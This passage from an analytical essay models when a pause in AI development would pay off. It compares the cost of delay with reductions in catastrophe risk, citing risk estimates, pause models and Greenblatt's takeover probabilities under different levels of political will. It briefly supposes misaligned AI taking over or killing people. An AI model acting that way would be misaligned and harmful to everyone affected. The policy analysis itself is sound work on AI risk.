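Guthmann added that nobody knows whether a human future in space would be good on balance. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Its expected value is a fifth of that of a future certain to be good. The expected loss from postponing it also falls to a fifth, so the required reduction in risk is still roughly one year divided by the length of the future.

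The year spent waiting does become more important relative to future years. If a year now is worth a tenth of a good future year, it is worth half of an average year in this uncertain future. If the future lasts a million years, the break-even risk reduction falls from 0.85 in a million to 0.45 in a million.

If a bad future is more likely than a good one, the test reverses. Delay postpones the harm, but preventing extinction makes the harm more likely, so a person with this view would support a delay only if it did not reduce the risk of extinction by too much. They would have more reason to improve the future than to prevent it. Replacing a bad future with one that is as good as the first was bad gains twice as much as replacing an empty future with that same good one, so the benefit of a delay spent on improving the values of those in charge could far exceed the loss from waiting.

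### If more people add less value

Some people doubt that a galaxy full of people is billions of times better than a planet full of them. How this doubt affects the answer depends on whether they place a limit on the value of the people alive at one time or of everyone who ever lives.

If diminishing returns apply to the population at any one time, a larger population makes each year only slightly better, but the future's value still grows in proportion to its length. The break-even reduction in risk stays near one in a million for a million-year future. The loss from cosmic expansion almost disappears, because losing three galaxies would hardly matter to a civilisation with billions.

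Ord's method can't handle a limit on the combined value of everyone who ever lives, because value would no longer add up across periods. A long future would get close to the limit even with one year less, so losing that year would remove almost no value. Avoiding extinction would still have great value, but that value would be limited, so the harm a delay does to people now alive would count for more in comparison.

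### Giving weight to both views

Many people care about the long-run future and also think that those now alive have a special claim. To break even, a one-year delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.65 percentage points if only the living count, but by only 0.0001 points (one in a million) if a million-year future counts. With the estimate from cosmic expansion, the break-even for the living alone is more than thirty million times the break-even for the long-run future.

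One approach is to take a weighted average of the two figures. This assumes that a catastrophe is equally bad on both views, but supporters of the long-run view think it is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Another approach is to count a year of life equally on both views. If the population stays at today's size for a million years, and each person alive today would otherwise get 1,400 years of life, a catastrophe is about 700 times as bad on the long-run view. A third approach is to treat a year's delay as equally bad on both views. The table gives the combined break-even in percentage points.

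| What the two views have in common | 1% weight on the long run | 10% weight | 50% weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A catastrophe is equally bad | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| A year of life counts equally | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| A year's delay is equally bad | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The choice of scale matters more than the weights. Counting years of life equally seems most natural, since people's lives matter on both views. In that row, Greenblatt's 0.002 points would correspond to a weight of about one-third on the long run, though Greenblatt didn't derive it this way. Barnett would accept a one-year delay for a ten-point reduction in risk, but not a ten-year delay for a one-point reduction, an average of 0.1 points a year. In the same row, rejecting the second trade is consistent with either a weight of less than 1% on the long run or Barnett's own view that a takeover would not destroy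 the long run's value.

However, if years of life count equally, the long-run view increasingly determines the answer as the possible future grows. With Bostrom's 10²³ people living for a billion years, giving the long-run view a weight of one in a trillion would lower the break-even to about two in a billion. Someone almost certain that only people alive today matter would then have to give those people's interests very little weight. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the method, but treating a catastrophe as equally bad on both views goes too far the other way, because it ignores how much more is at stake on the long-run view.

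Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. Philosophers sometimes imagine a moral parliament, in which each view has delegates in proportion to its weight and the delegates negotiate over many decisions at once. Delegates for the long run would care very little about losing a year and a great deal about safety. In return for a delay, they could offer people now alive something else, such as more money for ordinary medicine. If that money prevented a tenth of the deaths during the waiting year, the break-even for people now alive would fall from 0.65 to 0.58 points. The long-run delegates could offer much more, because they would be giving up almost nothing they cared about.

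## Could one year of delay reduce the risk by that much?

In the reference economy, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.64 percentage points. If the baseline risk is 5%, the year of safety work has to remove about 13% of it. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, again with log utility, a 2% discount rate and a time shift.

| Baseline risk | Break-even (percentage points) | Share of the baseline risk |
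|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.71 | 71% |
| 5% | 0.64 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 0.37 | 1.8% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.6% |
| 40% | 0 | 0% |

A higher baseline risk makes a delay easier to justify in two ways. It lowers the expected loss from waiting, so the risk reduction needed to break even is half as large at a 20% risk as at a 1% risk. The larger effect is that the same proportional cut removes 20 times as much risk at 20% as at 1%.

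People who are unsure of the baseline risk should average the risks they consider possible. If 1% and 20% seem equally likely, the average risk is 10.5% and the break-even reduction is 0.54 percentage points. Safety work that removed the same share of the risk in both cases would have to remove about 5% of it. Averaging the shares in the table instead would wrongly give 36%.

Expert estimates of the risk vary by at least this much. According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but has also put the existential threat above 50%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) gives two more recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The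 safety researcher Buck Shlegeris sees perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in a disaster such as a major war.

These estimates only approximate the baseline risk. Shlegeris includes disasters that most people would survive, and a forecast for the next 10 or 20 years already allows for some of the safety work people will do in that time. But if the risk of launching now is about 10%, a year's work would need to remove only about one-eighteenth of it to justify the delay.

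### How much might a year of safety work achieve?

Nobody has measured how quickly safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the available figures are guesses or assumptions. In the LessWrong discussion of Grace's post, Greenblatt guessed that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk, because it would greatly increase total safety work. Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, but acknowledged giving little justification for this.

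Halving the risk in five years at a steady rate means removing 13% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year would remove 0.65 percentage points, almost exactly the break-even, and the second would remove only 0.56, which is below it. So even someone who accepts Greenblatt's guess could reasonably stop after one year if they think the risk is 5%, though Greenblatt has much higher risks in mind.

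Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of political will. The estimate is 7% if countries cooperate closely and allow ten years for safety work, and 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. If the ten years accounted for the whole difference, each year would remove about 21% of the remaining risk. But the two cases also differ in how much people spend on safety and how carefully they act, and a year of delay would not change those things by itself.

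Houlden (2024) added a pause to Jones's simpler model, in which society can switch the AI off. In one version, AI raises growth to 30% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers that yearly risk by 5% or 10%. The pause was worthwhile only if extra income stayed fairly valuable as people got richer, and if either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the risk by 10%. It raised the value of the future by at most 3.27%, and lowered it by about 0.4% in the cases where it did harm.

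One reason for this pattern is that when extra income quickly loses its value, society runs the AI for only a few years. The total risk is then small, so a pause can't reduce it by much. In the reference economy, the AI can't be switched off, and the same change in the value of income makes a delay easier to justify.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% a year during it. In the original results, the best length was often zero, though in some cases it was five or 13 years. At 10% a year, a five-year pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause would lower it to 0.27%. But in August 2025 Houlden announced that the code had sometimes picked a pause that was better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, pausing was best in more cases. The original results therefore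 understate the case for a pause and are not reliable evidence that the best length is usually zero.

In a post for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead gives an example with a slower rate, in which 20 more years of research would halve the risk. The table converts all these figures to steady yearly rates and applies them to two baselines.

| Assumption | Share of remaining risk removed each year | First-year fall from 5% (points) | First-year fall from 20% (points) |
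|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beckstead, risk halves in 20 years | 3.4% | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| Houlden, 5% in six months | 9.8% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt, risk halves in five years | 13% | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| Houlden, 10% in six months | 19% | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Greenblatt, 75% to 7% in ten years | 21% | 1.06 | 4.2 |
| Break-even | | 0.64 | 0.37 |

If the baseline risk is 5%, people who disagree moderately about how quickly safety research reduces risk will also disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. At a 20% baseline, even the slowest rate is almost twice what is needed to justify the delay. Barnett's "tiny amount" would then be too small only if a year's work removed less than 1/55 of the risk.

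A year of delay may not remove the same share of the risk at every baseline. It might remove a smaller share if the risk is high because alignment is very hard, or if the risk is low because researchers have already solved the easier problems. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI systems help them. But breaking even requires much less than that. If the risk starts at 5%, a year of delay only has to lower it to 4.36%.

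*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group had earlier predicted that a race to build it would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. If the risk of extinction alone were above 40%, a first year of delay would be worthwhile in the reference economy even without any safety progress, so the group and its critics disagree mainly about how dangerous it would be to carry on without a delay.

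### Early or late?

Bostrom expects the value of a year to depend heavily on when it comes. Before highly capable systems exist, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope that the lessons carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore divides safety progress into phases:

| Phase | Possible length | Safety progress |
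|---|---|---|
| Before capable systems exist | Until they arrive | Moderate |
| Just after they exist | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Later | Several years | Moderate again |
| Afterward | Indefinite | Very slow |

With this pattern, the best pause after capable systems exist often lasts a few months to a few years. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of work removes 5% of the risk if done before capable systems exist and 30% if done just after. If the risk starts at 5%, the earlier year lowers it by 0.25 percentage points and the later year by 1.5, so only the later year would justify a year's delay.

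Bostrom's model sometimes recommends speeding up the first phase to reach the productive period sooner, then pausing. If the world reached capable systems a year earlier and then waited a year, the benefits would arrive on the original date, but a year of faster safety progress would replace a year of moderate progress. This works only if developers stop once they have capable systems. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal. Bostrom worries that people would see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered more.

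A pause can also help by showing how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, developers start out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. They test the system each time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

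The test lets developers launch sooner if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, though it doesn't make anything safer by itself. With a fixed launch date a year away, they would learn the same things but launch whatever the results were. As Bostrom notes, the benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Other dangers in the waiting year

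Beckstead compares the risk from AI with the other dangers people would face during a year of delay, using a survey of attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe AI would make those dangers negligible.

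Getting AI a year sooner then removes 0.16 points of other risk, so it makes extinction less likely overall unless it increases the AI risk by more than 3.29% of its original size. Safety work during a year of delay therefore has to remove about 3.3% of the AI risk to keep the total risk from rising. Halving the AI risk over 20 years would remove an average of 0.125 points a year, which is less than 0.16, so at that pace speeding AI up would be safer.

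The required share depends mainly on how dangerous AI is compared with everything else:

| AI risk compared with all other risks | Share of AI risk that one year must remove |
|---|---:|
| One-tenth as large | 11.76% |
| Three-tenths as large | 3.92% |
| Equal | 1.18% |
| Three times as large | 0.39% |
| Ten times as large | 0.12% |

These figures compare one risk of extinction with another and leave out AI's benefits. If the reference economy also faces a 0.16% risk during the year of delay, the break-even reduction in risk rises from 0.64 to about 0.80 percentage points, or 16% of a 5% baseline risk.

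Beckstead has little confidence in the survey's numbers and points out that other risks are unlikely to be spread evenly over the century. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 and a dangerous new manufacturing technology in 2060, moving AI's arrival by a year would not change the risk from that technology. Safe AI might also leave some dangers in place, such as nuclear weapons. Both considerations suggest that 0.16 points is too high for the next year.

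On the other hand, a late pause might make the year itself more dangerous. Bostrom mentions AI systems short of full superintelligence that could still help people make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones. If developers paused with such systems already in wide use, the world would face these dangers without the more advanced AI that might defend against them.

### Less careful rivals and unused chips

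If careful developers wait but others don't, a less careful one might launch first. Suppose a year's work would lower the careful developers' risk of causing a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, but a rival whose system carried a 20% risk might overtake them during that year. If the chance of being overtaken were above about 6%, the delay would increase the overall risk. If it were about 2%, the delay would reduce the risk only enough to break even.

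If the United States alone paused for a year, it could lose its whole lead over China. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland proposes negotiating an international slowdown and, if that fails, going as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security might push the work into secret military programmes. An international ban could cover those programmes too if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the hardest kind of pause to end.

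A pause might also be followed by unusually fast progress if companies kept building chips and improving algorithms while they held back new models. People would then have less time to learn from each generation of AI before the next one arrived. A one-year pause could take several months away from the stage when Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive.

But the same stockpile also lowers the delay's economic cost by helping the economy catch up. When the reference economy returned to its original path within ten years, the break-even fell from 0.64 to about 0.07 points. It would be a mistake to count the fast catch-up as a danger and still calculate the delay's cost as if the boom arrived a full year late. Governments could also limit how fast companies use the stored computing power, or require them to spend much of it on safety research, but either rule would have to remain in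 force after the pause ended.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

In the main model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, government policy gives faster growth a second way to make the world safer, besides shortening the time spent at dangerous levels of technology. The level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. Policymakers choose the share x that people actually consume and give up the rest to make the world safer. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then

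δ = k × A^α × x^β

where k sets the overall level of risk, α measures how much danger technology adds and β measures how well the sacrifices work. In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, while giving up 10% of consumption cuts it by 19%.

At first, people are too poor for any sacrifice to seem worthwhile, so the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume to be safer, and the risk eventually falls. Faster growth brings that safer period forward. The prospect of a better future can also persuade people to take more care now. The argument requires γ above 1, because under log utility (γ = 1) the risk falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

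In the example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An extra year at today's risk would therefore lower the chance of survival by roughly 0.065 points. This loss is about a tenth of the reference economy's break-even of 0.64 points, so a delay that reduced the risk by the full 0.64 points would easily make up for it.

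It is also doubtful that the model counts against delaying AI at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe banning a risky production process as one way to lower x. Delaying AI while leaving other technology alone might therefore be the kind of sacrifice their richer society makes. They say explicitly that the model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

The result can also fail when the danger comes from developing technology quickly. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Without any policy response, the total risk from moving between two levels of technology is proportional to

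speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, as with the series of dangerous experiments. Going half as fast halves the total risk if ζ is 2, but raises it by 41% if ζ is one-half. For AI, a value above 1 seems plausible, since a developer in a hurry may train the next model before understanding the last one.

Good policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This works best if one safety measure protects against many dangers at once, as wastewater monitoring can for several biological experiments, and less well if every laboratory needs its own precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policymakers balance safety against consumption correctly, and they acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. The race between AI companies may be such a failure, since each company has reason to spend less on safety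 than would be best for everyone.

### When the announced delay is not the real one

Announcing a year's delay doesn't mean the technology will arrive a year later. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay sets the technology back by only two to three days because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

The loss from waiting depends on the real delay. In the reference economy, two or three days require a fall in risk of only about 0.004 percentage points, less than a thousandth of a 5% baseline risk. Waiting periods before companies use new models in AI research may have larger effects. Lifland estimates how long they would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work:

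| Measure | Median real delay | Break-even (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 0.004 |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 4 weeks | 0.05 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.19–0.27 |

The first row refers to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The other two rows are for a rule that stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and in the last row the rule also starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

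A short delay in actual progress can still make AI usefully safer. Anthropic will spend six more weeks on security and alignment before it starts training its next model, delaying progress by two or three days. If that model accounted for a tenth of a 5% baseline risk, the extra work would need to remove only about 1% of that share to be worth the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from making its models more capable to making them safer, which could reduce the risk for much longer than six weeks.
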